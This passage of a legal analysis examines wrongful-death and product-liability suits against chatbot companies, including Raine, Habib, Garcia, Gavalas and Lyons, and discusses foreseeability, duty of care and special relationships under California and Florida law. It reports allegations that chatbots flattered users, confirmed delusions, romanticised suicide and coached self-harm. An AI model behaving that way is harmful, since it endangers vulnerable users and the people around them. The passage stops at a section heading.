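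The number of lawsuits against OpenAI has kept growing. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued in a California state court over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated lawsuits before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most accuse OpenAI of strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, an issue Focal News still described as central to the litigation. No ruling on a demurrer and no trial date had been reported.

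### Habib v. OpenAI

One of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, whose son Mathias died in April 2026 at age 15. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists his suit among four filed in San Francisco on October 14. James Gates, Garrett Works and Mariah Hill filed the other three. Tech Justice Law, which represents Habib, expected all four to join the coordinated proceeding.

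Mathias began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about his faith, according to Focal News. The complaint alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and raised dark ideas about existence without being asked. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*) that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

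According to the complaint, Mathias told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March 2026 and asked whether he should act on them. The family alleges that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. They also allege that on April 22 he told ChatGPT he wanted social media posts to appear after his death, and that it helped him.

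Much of this conversation would look harmless in a philosophy class. A word such as "flourishing" is not a warning sign, and OpenAI could argue that no reasonable company would treat Stoicism as a danger. That argument is much harder to make about the alleged messages from late March, because by then the user had stated the danger himself.

Habib's case is also stronger on timing than Raine's. By April 2026, OpenAI had publicly warned about long conversations and estimated how many of its users showed signs of suicidal planning. Habib's lawyers can cite both to show what the company knew before his son died.

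### Two lawsuits over one murder-suicide

On August 5, 2025, Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in the Connecticut home they shared. Both estates are suing OpenAI. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court in San Francisco in early December 2025, and its case is now in the coordinated proceeding. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court on December 29, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025).

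Soelberg had been married with two children and had worked for technology companies for many years. In *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation*, Hagens Berman, the law firm representing his estate, describes a decline from 2018 that included divorce, unsafe drinking and suicidal behaviour. He turned to ChatGPT for "consolation and advice" and spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o about his life and his delusions. The chatbot allegedly told him that he was not crazy, that there were computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to kill him. In one exchange the firm quotes, the chatbot told him he was the one person in a thousand who would look up in the street and recognise a sign from God.

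Both estates bring wrongful death and survival claims, and allege defective design, failure to warn, negligence and violations of California's unfair competition law. OpenAI would struggle to blame Adams for how the conversations went, because she never took part in them. But Soelberg did take part, and he killed someone. Even if Lyons wins, a jury could reduce the award for Soelberg's share of the fault, as the jury did in Cabral's case.

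In March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because it largely overlapped with the Adams case. OpenAI relied on the Colorado River doctrine, which lets a federal court defer to a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he found "substantial doubt" that the Adams case would resolve the federal one, and that he accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law.

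Seeborg's five-page order decided only that the federal case could continue alongside the state one. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective, whether OpenAI owed Soelberg a duty of care or whether the conversations caused his death. Hagens Berman lists the result as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which is accurate but could mislead readers into thinking the judge had approved the claims. The case is now before Judge William Orrick, and no ruling on the merits has been reported.

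One of Seeborg's reasons does bear on foreseeability. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the Adams case is about a killing and the Lyons case is about a suicide. Seeborg pointed out that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk OpenAI knew or should have known about, and that the risk to Soelberg might not be the same as the risk to his mother. On this reasoning, evidence that OpenAI expected some users to be suicidal would not automatically prove that it should have expected one to attack a relative.

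### The lawsuits over Google's Gemini

Google also faces lawsuits over its chatbot, Gemini. Joel Gavalas sued in a California federal court on March 4, 2026, over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), Jonathan first used Gemini for ordinary purposes, such as help with his writing. Over two months, the conversations allegedly drew him into a delusional spiral, during which he scouted a possible "mass casualty attack" before killing himself. His father describes the end as a "four-day descent into violent missions and coached suicide".

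If that description is accurate, the worst of the danger developed in under a week. A monthly review of users' conversations would have missed it, but a check for sudden changes might have caught it.

Google said in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that its models "generally perform well in these types of challenging conversations" but are not perfect. It also said that it works with mental health professionals on safeguards and that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI. This is largely an argument that Google took reasonable care, so it would help more against a negligence claim than a strict liability claim.

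AI Law Wiki's page on *Gavalas v. Google LLC* lists wrongful death based on negligence among the main claims and gives June 2, 2026 as the date of the first scheduling conference. No ruling on a motion to dismiss has been reported.

A North Carolina couple have sued Google over a version of Gemini that their 13-year-old daughter used on a school-issued laptop. They allege that it led the previously healthy girl into a "life-threatening obsession" and coached her in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. The case has moved to federal court in California.

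The school setting could make the girl's age easier to foresee. A company that offers a chatbot to the general public can say it did not know a particular user was a child, but Google would find it hard to say that about someone using a laptop that a school had given to a pupil.

### Lawsuits by victims of mass shootings

The alleged attack on strangers in the Gavalas case never took place. Other plaintiffs are suing over attacks that did, although some of these cases concern planning more than emotional dependence on a chatbot.

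On September 2, 2026, students and others who were present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

In Florida, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman who killed her husband at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the First Amendment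 does not protect the company's conduct. A ruling on OpenAI's motion could show how a federal judge in Florida treats foreseeability when the victim never used the chatbot.

### How the state attorneys general's lawsuits differ

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced eight more lawsuits. The eight states used the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the states' complaints, but each state filed in its own courts. Courts in nine states may therefore consider many of the same claims at the same time, and could disagree.

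The October complaints describe some of the same harms as the families' lawsuits, including suicide, violence and encouragement of delusions. They also criticise sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as ways to make users dependent. But their main accusation is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some allegations are unrelated to emotional conversation, such as those about bad tax advice, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

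A family suing in tort has to connect the company's conduct to one person's injury. An attorney general suing under a consumer-protection law generally has to prove that the company misled consumers, but not that a chatbot caused any particular death. The state can seek financial penalties and a court order changing how the company behaves, while a family usually seeks damages for its own loss. OpenAI could lose a consumer-protection case without any court deciding that it owed a user a duty of care.

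The states' cases could still produce evidence that families can use. The complaints allege that whistleblowers and other insiders had given OpenAI reason to know about the dangers, and that it kept releasing models without enough safety testing. If internal documents support this, they would help show what the company knew about the risk to users in general, and when, but would be much less useful for showing what it knew about Adam Raine or Mathias Habib.

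## When is harm from a long conversation foreseeable?

Whether a jury finds harm foreseeable may depend on how specifically the harm is described. OpenAI's lawyers could ask whether anyone could have foreseen that one particular reply, on one particular night, would lead to Adam Raine's death, and almost nobody could have. His parents' lawyers could ask instead whether the company should have foreseen that a chatbot might deepen a user's suicidal thinking, and it is hard to answer no.

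American courts usually prefer the more general description, so the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen, as in McCain's case. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car ran into a phone booth while the man inside was struggling with a jammed door. The Supreme Court of California let his claim go forward because a jury could find it foreseeable that a car might hit someone in a booth beside a busy road, whether or not anyone could have foreseen that particular driver or the jammed door.

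### How general a description California courts use

California judges often rely on a footnote in *Ballard v. Uribe*, a 1986 decision of the Supreme Court of California. Frank Uribe, a subcontractor, parked a truck-mounted lift with a broken stabilising cable in another contractor's fenced yard. He left the keys in it and no warning sign. Percy Ballard, who worked for the other contractor and didn't know about the cable, went up in the basket. It flipped and threw him about 35 feet to the ground.

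In the footnote, Justice Grodin explained that a judge deciding duty considers a whole "category of negligent conduct" and leaves the particular facts to the jury. Uribe had argued that the fence set his case apart. The court answered that the fence might persuade a jury he had been careful, but the owner of heavy machinery owed a duty of care wherever the machinery stood.

How a court categorizes the defendant's conduct can decide a case. California's Supreme Court held in 1954 that someone who leaves the keys in an ordinary parked car owes no duty to a person injured by a thief's bad driving. The court described Uribe's conduct as failing to control dangerous construction machinery, and Ballard won. He might have lost if the court had described it as leaving keys in a vehicle. A judge in a chatbot case could likewise describe the conduct as "releasing software that answers questions" or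 as "offering a product that holds long, intimate conversations with people who may be suicidal".

In Cabral's case, the Supreme Court of California explained that a judge deciding duty should avoid too much detail, because a judge who rules on the particular facts takes over the jury's job. It cited *Jackson v. Ryder Truck Rental, Inc* (1993), a California Court of Appeal case in which a passing driver hit a man standing at the roadside. The man's family accused Ryder of maintaining his truck badly. Ryder argued that nobody could have foreseen an accident four feet inside the line marking the road's edge, but the Court of Appeal rejected this as an "ultra-specific" way to define the risk. A chatbot company that defines the risk as one reply on one night would be making much the same argument.

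Cabral's widow also had evidence that other people had anticipated the danger. A highway engineer testified that, under freeway safety standards, massive obstacles should not be within 30 feet of traffic. The people who wrote those standards must have expected vehicles to leave the road. A chatbot company's own rules on suicide could be used as evidence in the same way, because they show which danger the company anticipated.

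*Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016) applied California's approach to harm that develops slowly. Johnny Kesner developed mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, after regularly staying with an uncle who worked at a brake factory. The Supreme Court of California held that employers who used asbestos owed a duty to members of their workers' households, who could breathe in fibres from the workers' clothes. The employer did not need to know about Kesner in particular. The court relied partly on 1972 federal workplace rules meant to keep contaminated clothing out of workers' homes.

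Harm from a long chatbot conversation is more like the harm in Kesner than the harm from a road accident, because it comes from repeated exposure and no single exposure looks like the cause. But scientists had established that asbestos causes mesothelioma, while the evidence that chatbots cause suicide or psychosis is much weaker. Families can therefore use Kesner more to describe the risk than to show that it was well known.

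If the risk is described only as "software may hurt someone", every injury is foreseeable and foreseeability no longer limits liability. One sensible way to choose a description is to ask what precautions a company could take against the risk it describes. If the risk is that long emotional conversations may deepen suicidal thinking, the company can test long conversations and change how the chatbot responds to despair. But it could not have done anything in advance about the risk that a particular reply would lead to a particular death. If a user kills someone, the victim's relatives need a different description, such as the risk that a chatbot will confirm a user's delusion that somebody is out to get him.

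Courts may require harm to be highly foreseeable before they impose a duty to take a burdensome precaution. The Supreme Court of California weighed foreseeability against the burden of the duty in *Kentucky Fried Chicken of Cal., Inc. v. Superior Court (Brown)*, a case about a business's duty to protect customers from other people's crimes. If judges apply this approach to chatbots, general evidence of danger might be enough to require a company to test long conversations, but not enough to require employees to read users' private chats.

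### When the listener does the harm

A chatbot company can also argue that it only supplied words and the user decided what to do. *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), which Open Casebook's *Duty I* reprints, helps plaintiffs because the defendant was a broadcaster. A Los Angeles radio station with many teenage listeners sent a disc jockey around the city by car and offered cash to the first person who found him. Two teenagers raced each other to his next stop and forced another driver off the road, killing him.

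The Supreme Court of California upheld the jury's verdict against the station. It considered reckless driving a foreseeable result of live broadcasts that urged young people to hurry, and it did not matter that the listeners were the ones driving. The contest had caused no earlier injuries, but the court attributed that to luck and did not count it in the station's favor.

Later courts have read the decision narrowly. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the California Court of Appeal refused to hold the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company liable for the suicide of a 19-year-old who had been listening to his music. The court distinguished the radio contest partly because Osbourne had not interacted with particular listeners or urged them on in real time. A chatbot does respond to one person in real time, so in this respect it is more like the radio station than the record. But the station's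 employees chose what to broadcast, whereas no OpenAI employee chose the words that ChatGPT sent to Adam Raine.

### Knowledge about users in general and about one user

What a company should have foreseen depends on what it knew or could have found out. Class-level knowledge is what a company knows or should know about the risk to users in general. User-level knowledge is the information its systems or staff have about the danger to, or from, one user. Either kind can be actual, meaning someone knew, or constructive, meaning a reasonable company would have known.

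| | Actual knowledge | Constructive knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Class-level | Staff have read test results showing that safeguards fail in long conversations | Reasonable testing, or published research, would have revealed the failures |
| User-level | An employee reads a user's messages about suicide | Software flags the messages, nobody looks, and a reasonable company would have made sure that someone or something responded |

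Class-level knowledge mainly supports claims about decisions that affect all users, such as how to design the product, what to test and whether to warn. User-level knowledge supports a claim that the company should have intervened to help a particular user. A family can bring both kinds of claim but needs different evidence for each, such as internal memos showing what the engineers knew at launch for the first and the user's transcript for the second.

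For ordinary negligence, constructive knowledge is usually enough. The jury in Ballard's case had to decide what Uribe "knew or should have known". Actual knowledge matters more for punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the plaintiff. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a company generally pays them only if someone in senior management took part in the conduct or approved it.

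That may be one reason the Raines changed their complaint. In October, Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that they were now accusing OpenAI of relaxing safeguards on self-harm conversations in the months before Adam's death. A news alert on the amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that the company did this twice to increase engagement, and describes a shift from a theory of "reckless indifference" to one of "intentional misconduct". If the Raines prove that OpenAI removed a suicide safeguard, the company will have difficulty claiming that it had never thought about the risk. OpenAI might still argue that it changed the rule in good faith, for instance because refusing to talk to a suicidal person can also do harm.

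### What OpenAI's software allegedly flagged

The original complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) contains the most detailed public allegations about a chatbot company's knowledge of an individual user. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores text and images for categories such as self-harm, analysed everything he sent. It allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The number of flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

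The parents also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They allege that by March he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, often past 2 a.m., and that its memory had recorded that he was 16 and considered it his "primary lifeline". Yet the last image he uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0 percent for self-harm risk.

A score of 90 percent measures the software's confidence that a message contained self-harm content, not the user's chance of attempting suicide. A novelist's draft could score just as high. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50 percent or less. The steady rise from week to week is therefore stronger evidence than the total, because a novelist is less likely to produce that pattern along with months of late nights and talk of a lifeline.

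It is also unclear when the software produced the scores. The Raines included them in their original complaint, before they could obtain OpenAI's internal records through discovery. OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, so the family's lawyers may have run Adam's saved chats through it themselves. In that case, the scores would be evidence of constructive knowledge because they would show what the software could have detected, but the company's own logs would be needed to show what it detected at the time.

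Both sides could use the score of 0 percent. OpenAI could argue that its software detected no danger at the most critical moment. The Raines could answer that the software failed because it assessed the image without the months of messages in the same account that explained it. They allege that OpenAI could also have analysed whole conversations, which would have revealed their son's isolation and preparations.

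OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It added that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. Both points may help OpenAI on breach and causation, but they make it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. ChatGPT had repeatedly responded to signs of danger, and OpenAI's systems had received Adam's account of his history.

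### Does an unread score count as knowledge?

Courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as the company's knowledge. The law does not treat software as an employee or as a person who can act as an agent. So if no employee saw the scores on Adam's messages, OpenAI may well succeed in arguing that it had no actual knowledge that he was in danger.

The defense that nobody read the score is much weaker on constructive knowledge. In *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), a shopper slipped on a puddle of milk, and nobody could tell how long it had been there. The Supreme Court of California held that if the store had not inspected the aisle within a reasonable time, the jury could infer that the milk had been there long enough for employees to find it. A chatbot company with an unread score is in a worse position than Kmart, because Kmart had no record of the puddle, while the company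 would have built and run a detector and chosen not to have anyone read its results.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a more direct route, in which courts would treat an AI system's predictive processing as a stand-in for foresight and its safety features as a stand-in for the standard of care, then trace both to the people who made the design choices. A high self-harm score would then be evidence of what the company could foresee, even if no one had read it. But this is only a proposal, and courts can reach much the same result by asking what a reasonable company would have done with the score.

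Choosing not to score messages should not protect a company if reasonable companies do score them. Privacy is a stronger reason for not having employees read flagged chats, but it does not justify leaving the chatbot's next reply unchanged, since software can change that reply without a human reading the chat.

### An invented conversation over sixty days

Suppose that Leo, a 19-year-old student, begins using a general-purpose chatbot with memory switched on in the spring of 2026. At first he wants help with statistics, but he comes to rely on the chatbot for companionship, and he takes his own life on day 60. The table shows what the company knows at four points.

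| Day | About users in general | About Leo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Some people who come for homework help later confide in the chatbot, and a few are suicidal | He is 19 and has a statistics exam |
| 21 | Nothing new | He is lonely, chats for three hours most nights and writes that nobody else listens |
| 41 | A new internal test shows that replies to despair get worse after weeks of conversation | He has stopped going to classes and writes that nobody would notice if he disappeared; no message scores above 30 percent |
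| 58 | Nothing new | He writes that he does not expect to be alive next week; the message scores 94 percent and no employee sees it |

Under the category approach, the judge reaches the same answer about duty on all four days, because the question concerns chatbots that hold long emotional conversations as a class, not Leo in particular. The company either owed him reasonable care from the start or never did. Whether the company's knowledge about a particular user can create an additional duty through a special relationship is a separate question. Breach and proximate cause depend much more on the day.

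Explaining standard deviation to the user on day 3 is not careless. If the company is at fault by then, the fault lies in earlier decisions, such as releasing the chatbot without testing long conversations. The danger of letting vulnerable people rely on an untested confidant would have made that release careless, so the user's death could still be within the scope of the fault. The two months that passed before the death do not by themselves make it too remote.

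By day 21, the company has reason to think that Leo is isolated, but millions of people are lonely and very few of them are about to die. A jury could hardly expect the company to call his parents. It might expect the chatbot to take easier steps, such as encouraging him to see his friends and suggesting that he stop for the night. If the chatbot instead tells him that it understands him better than his friends do, that reply will be much harder to defend. At this stage, the most predictable result is that Leo withdraws further from other people, while his suicide is foreseeable but much less likely.

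Foreseeability would probably be hardest to decide on day 41. Leo has not mentioned suicide or a plan, and the software has rated every message as low risk. But the absences, the late nights and the remark about disappearing are all in the same account, and together they look like a serious decline. The jury would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have connected them. The company also now knows from the new test result that its safeguards are weakest for people who have been talking to the chatbot for weeks, so it needs a good reason to keep the service running unchanged.

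On day 58 Leo states the danger himself, and his suicide is the harm that a reasonable person would fear. The dispute about breach is now about whether the response was adequate. The company may argue that showing him a crisis line was enough, while his parents may argue that the chatbot should have dropped every other subject or that the company should have alerted someone. The company may also contest proximate cause by arguing that suicide is a superseding cause, and foreseeability alone may not settle that issue.

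A later mistake by the company makes it easier for Leo's parents to show that the harm was foreseeable, but harder to show that a better response would have prevented it. A response on day 58 would have had only two days to help. A better-designed chatbot would have had more than five weeks from day 21, but at that point far less about Leo himself suggested danger. His parents' lawyers would therefore be wise to bring both a claim about the chatbot's design and a claim about the company's failure to respond to him.

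### Can a company foresee what it cannot predict?

Nobody at a chatbot company writes the replies, and the same message can produce different ones. Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) argues that being unable to predict AI errors is a serious problem for negligence law. The paper is about people who use AI to make decisions, such as doctors. A doctor who cannot tell which recommendation will be wrong has trouble guarding against it.

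Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that developers cannot know which specific error a model will make in response to a new input. Proximate cause, in Yao's view, becomes a fiction that courts apply after the event if neither the developer nor the user can foresee how the harm will occur. Mukherjee and Chang warn that an AI system's autonomy can shield the people behind it by obscuring what they foresaw and intended.

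The best reply, which Yao credits to Anat Lior, is that failures can be foreseeable as a class even when no single failure is. A casino can predict its takings for the year without being able to predict any single spin of the wheel. This reply works better against a chatbot company than against Selbst's doctor, because the company can run thousands of test conversations and count how many go wrong, while the doctor sees one recommendation at a time. Under a recent California law, AB 316, a defendant also cannot escape liability merely by arguing that its AI acted autonomously, which is the simplest version of the defence.

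Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that some chatbot failures can be calculated. Using a much simplified model of how a chatbot chooses its next word, they show how accurate legal writing can suddenly give way to invented court cases at a step they can compute. They conclude that such errors are a "foreseeable engineering risk" rather than a random glitch. But their example is a legal brief, and nobody has shown that the same calculation predicts when a chatbot will start to encourage despair. Even so, plaintiffs do not have to show that the company could have worked out when the next failure would occur.

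Yao accepts Lior's point and thinks it can help establish that a developer owes some duty of care, but not how to divide the fault between developer and user. Yao suggests using the interaction log to find where the AI departed from what the user had authorised. That might work for an AI agent that books the wrong flight, but not for Leo's conversation, because he never gave the chatbot a task from which it could depart.

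Jane Bambauer's *Negligent AI Speech* (2023) starts from duty rather than foreseeability. People commonly give each other bad advice, and the harm is often easy to foresee. But courts rarely hold them liable for careless words unless a relationship, such as the one between doctor and patient, justifies relying on the advice. If judges treat a chatbot's replies like ordinary careless speech, a family could lose even after proving that the harm was foreseeable.

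### Few deaths among many users

A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users has a weak argument that it had no reason to expect any deaths, even if almost all of those users come to no harm. A tiny risk to each user adds up, and OpenAI has published its own estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. The radio station in *Weirum* could not rely on its clean record, and a chatbot company knows much more about its audience than the station did.

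A company's argument that it could not foresee the harm is much stronger when the question is which user was in danger. Suppose that 100 out of 100 million users will take their own lives this week, and that a detector identifies 90 of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag about a million people who are not about to die, or roughly 11,000 for every person it correctly identifies. A company could reasonably refuse to send the police to a million homes. But a kinder and more careful reply does little harm even when the alarm is false, so the high number of false alarms does not justify letting a chatbot encourage a flagged user to withdraw from his family.

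### The problem of hindsight

Jurors in a death case know how the conversation ended, which can make harmless messages look ominous. A discussion of Stoic philosophy in Mathias Habib's case reads differently once the reader knows he died. A company can fairly ask the jury to consider each message as it would have appeared on the day he sent it. Automated scores can help because the software scores messages without information about the outcome. If OpenAI's logs show that it flagged more than 20 of Adam Raine's messages a week while he was alive, the company cannot attribute that pattern to hindsight.

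Hindsight can also distort class-level knowledge. Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now* (December 2025), written for plaintiffs' lawyers, calls the harms "foreseeable consequences of design choices that OpenAI has acknowledged". But the acknowledgement it cites is OpenAI's August 2025 warning, which came after Adam died and so does not by itself show what the company knew before his death. The Raines also allege that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's self-harm safeguards almost entirely with single prompts. If that is true, the jury would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have tested longer conversations and what those tests would have revealed.

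## Does a chatbot company owe a duty of care to users and to people they harm?

Under American law, a person who creates a risk normally owes reasonable care to the people it endangers. A duty to protect someone from a risk that arose elsewhere exists only in limited circumstances, mainly when there is a special relationship, such as the one between a therapist and a patient. A stranger who watches someone drown therefore usually owes that person nothing, even if a rescue would have been easy, while a stranger who pushed the swimmer in would be liable. The drowning is equally foreseeable in both cases, so foreseeability cannot explain the difference.

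Both descriptions can fit the same chatbot conversation. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI released a product that deepened their son's suicidal thinking, which would make the company the source of at least part of the danger. OpenAI has pointed out that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT. On that account, the company was not the source of the danger, and his parents' complaint is really that it did not rescue him.

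The Restatement (Third) considers a defendant's conduct as a whole. A driver who doesn't brake has failed to act, but he isn't a bystander, because he was driving the car. If a chatbot had spent weeks telling Leo, the invented student, that it understood him better than his friends did, its failure to respond properly on day 58 would be part of the conduct that endangered him. If it had only helped him with statistics until he mentioned suicide, the company would be much more like the stranger by the water.

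The radio station in *Weirum* argued that it had no duty to control its listeners. The Supreme Court of California rejected this because the family was suing over a danger the station had created, not over a failure to intervene. Chatbot companies can cite *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which a man died after buying drugs from someone he had met on a website where strangers could discuss any subject. A federal appeals court held that the site owed him no duty, because its tools for recommending groups and announcing new posts treated every subject alike and had not created the risk. A chatbot company would find it harder to call its product neutral, since its own software writes half the conversation.

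### Garcia and Florida's "zone of risk"

Character Technologies argued that it had no special relationship with Sewell Setzer. In Florida, a person normally has a duty to prevent another's suicide only after taking custody and control of them, as a hospital does with a confined patient. Megan Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son and relied instead on its control over the app. In her May 2025 order, Judge Anne Conway found that Garcia had cited no authority for this argument.

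Conway still found a duty, because in her view the defendants had created a foreseeable danger when they released the app and were in a position to control it. She took the rule from *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation*, under which a duty arises whenever human activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew about the dangers.

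McCain fits the facts in one respect, because the power company supplied the electricity, just as Character Technologies supplied both the app and the software that wrote the replies. But the danger of cutting a live cable with a machine is well known, while researchers still disagree about how often chatbots make people worse. A company that could show at trial how little anyone knew in 2023 might weaken the finding of duty.

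Conway's reasoning does not depend on Sewell's age, his attachment to the Daenerys character or anything he typed. Taken literally, it would impose a duty on almost any company that released a chatbot knowing of such risks, and would leave little of Florida's rule about other people's suicides. An appeals court might have narrowed it, but Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). Rinkerman, a lawyer, thinks it is too early to say whether Florida is leading a trend or is an outlier.

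### The Rowland factors applied to a chatbot company

Before making an exception to the general duty of care, California judges weigh factors from *Rowland v. Christian*, in which a guest cut his hand on a cracked tap that his host had known about. Here the exception would cover all companies offering chatbots that hold long emotional conversations.

The foreseeability of harm favours a duty, especially for conversations after OpenAI published its warning and estimates in 2025. Certainty of injury is easy to show when a person has died. It is less clear when someone sues over months of delusion, because the judge must consider how reliably courts can identify and measure that kind of harm.

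The companies have a better argument about how closely their conduct is connected to the injury, since the user's own decision comes between the chatbot's reply and the death. But if the danger is that a chatbot may influence that decision, the decision does not make the connection remote. A family's case on this factor is stronger when the chatbot spent weeks encouraging despair than when it supplied ordinary information.

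When California courts weigh moral blame, they usually look for more than ordinary carelessness, such as knowledge of the danger, a financial benefit from it, or much greater control than the victim had. If the Raines proved their allegation that OpenAI relaxed its self-harm safeguards to increase engagement, it would count heavily against the company. A company that had tested long conversations and delayed a release to fix the problems it found would deserve little blame, even if someone later died.

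The policy of preventing future harm also favours a duty, because only the company can retrain the model or change what its memory stores. The next factor, the burden on the defendant and the consequences for the community, depends on what the duty would require. Testing conversations before release is a normal cost of making a product. Having employees read everyone's chats would be expensive and would reduce the privacy of users who had done nothing wrong.

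Insurance is the last factor and probably the least important. A very large company can absorb or insure against claims that would put a small app maker out of business. But insurers would have to price a harm whose frequency nobody has measured, so this factor currently does little for either side.

On this weighing, a blanket exemption for chatbot companies looks hard to justify, but a narrower one is more plausible. A court could hold that a company owes a duty of care in designing and testing its chatbot, but has no duty to alert a user's family or the police.

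The Supreme Court of California held in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that the Rowland factors cannot create a duty to protect someone from a danger that the defendant did not create. Three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them when they were teenagers sued the sport's national governing body and the US Olympic Committee. They argued that the factors alone could make the Olympic Committee responsible for protecting them. Under the court's ruling, plaintiffs must first show a special relationship or another recognised ground for a duty to protect. A judge then uses the factors to decide whether to limit that duty. The athletes could sue the governing body, which had the power to bar the coach from competitions, but they could not sue the Olympic Committee.

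Under Brown, whether the company owes a duty can depend on how the judge describes the chatbot's part in the harm. If the family persuades the judge that the company created the risk, the company owes a duty by default. Otherwise, the family must show a special relationship or a promise to establish one.

### Therapists, universities and pastors

*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) is the best-known case on special relationships. A patient at a university hospital told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but soon let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is a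 serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

A chatbot company has no clinical licence and does not agree to treat anyone, but its software may receive the same confession a therapist would hear. *Tarasoff* is of limited help to the relatives of a suicidal user, because the patient in that case threatened someone else. In *Bellah v. Greenspan* (1978), the California Court of Appeal refused to require a psychiatrist to warn the parents of a suicidal adult patient. If a psychiatrist had no such duty, a court is unlikely to impose one on a software company.

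In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), a student attacked Katherine Rosen in a chemistry laboratory at UCLA. University staff knew that he had been hearing voices and accusing other students of insulting him. The court held that a university has a special relationship with its students during classes and similar activities, because students depend on it for a safe place to learn and it controls the classroom. The court observed that such relationships cover a limited community rather than the general public.

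Families could argue that a chatbot company fits this description because some users depend on the product, the company controls how it behaves, and the duty would extend only to people with accounts. But a chatbot company cannot make a user hand over a weapon or see a doctor, whereas a university can remove a dangerous student from a laboratory. Hundreds of millions of account holders would also be an unusually large group to call a limited community.

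*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) is a serious obstacle for families suing chatbot companies. Kenneth Nally killed himself at 24 after receiving counselling from pastors at his church. While in hospital after an earlier attempt, he had told two of them that he was sorry it had not succeeded, and they did not pass this on. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The Supreme Court of California held that counsellors who were not therapists owed no such duty, and that knowing about a danger does not by itself create a special relationship. The court also worried that liability would discourage people from offering help.

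If the pastors owed Nally no duty of care after hearing this, a company can argue that it owes none when its software receives a similar message. But the pastors were not selling a product to millions of people, and they had encouraged Nally to see doctors. The Nallys also complained that the pastors had done too little, whereas a family might accuse a chatbot of praising the idea of suicide. A chatbot company can rely on *Nally* most easily when the chatbot's replies were kind and sensible but it did not involve anyone else.

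### Do intimacy, memory or promises change the answer?

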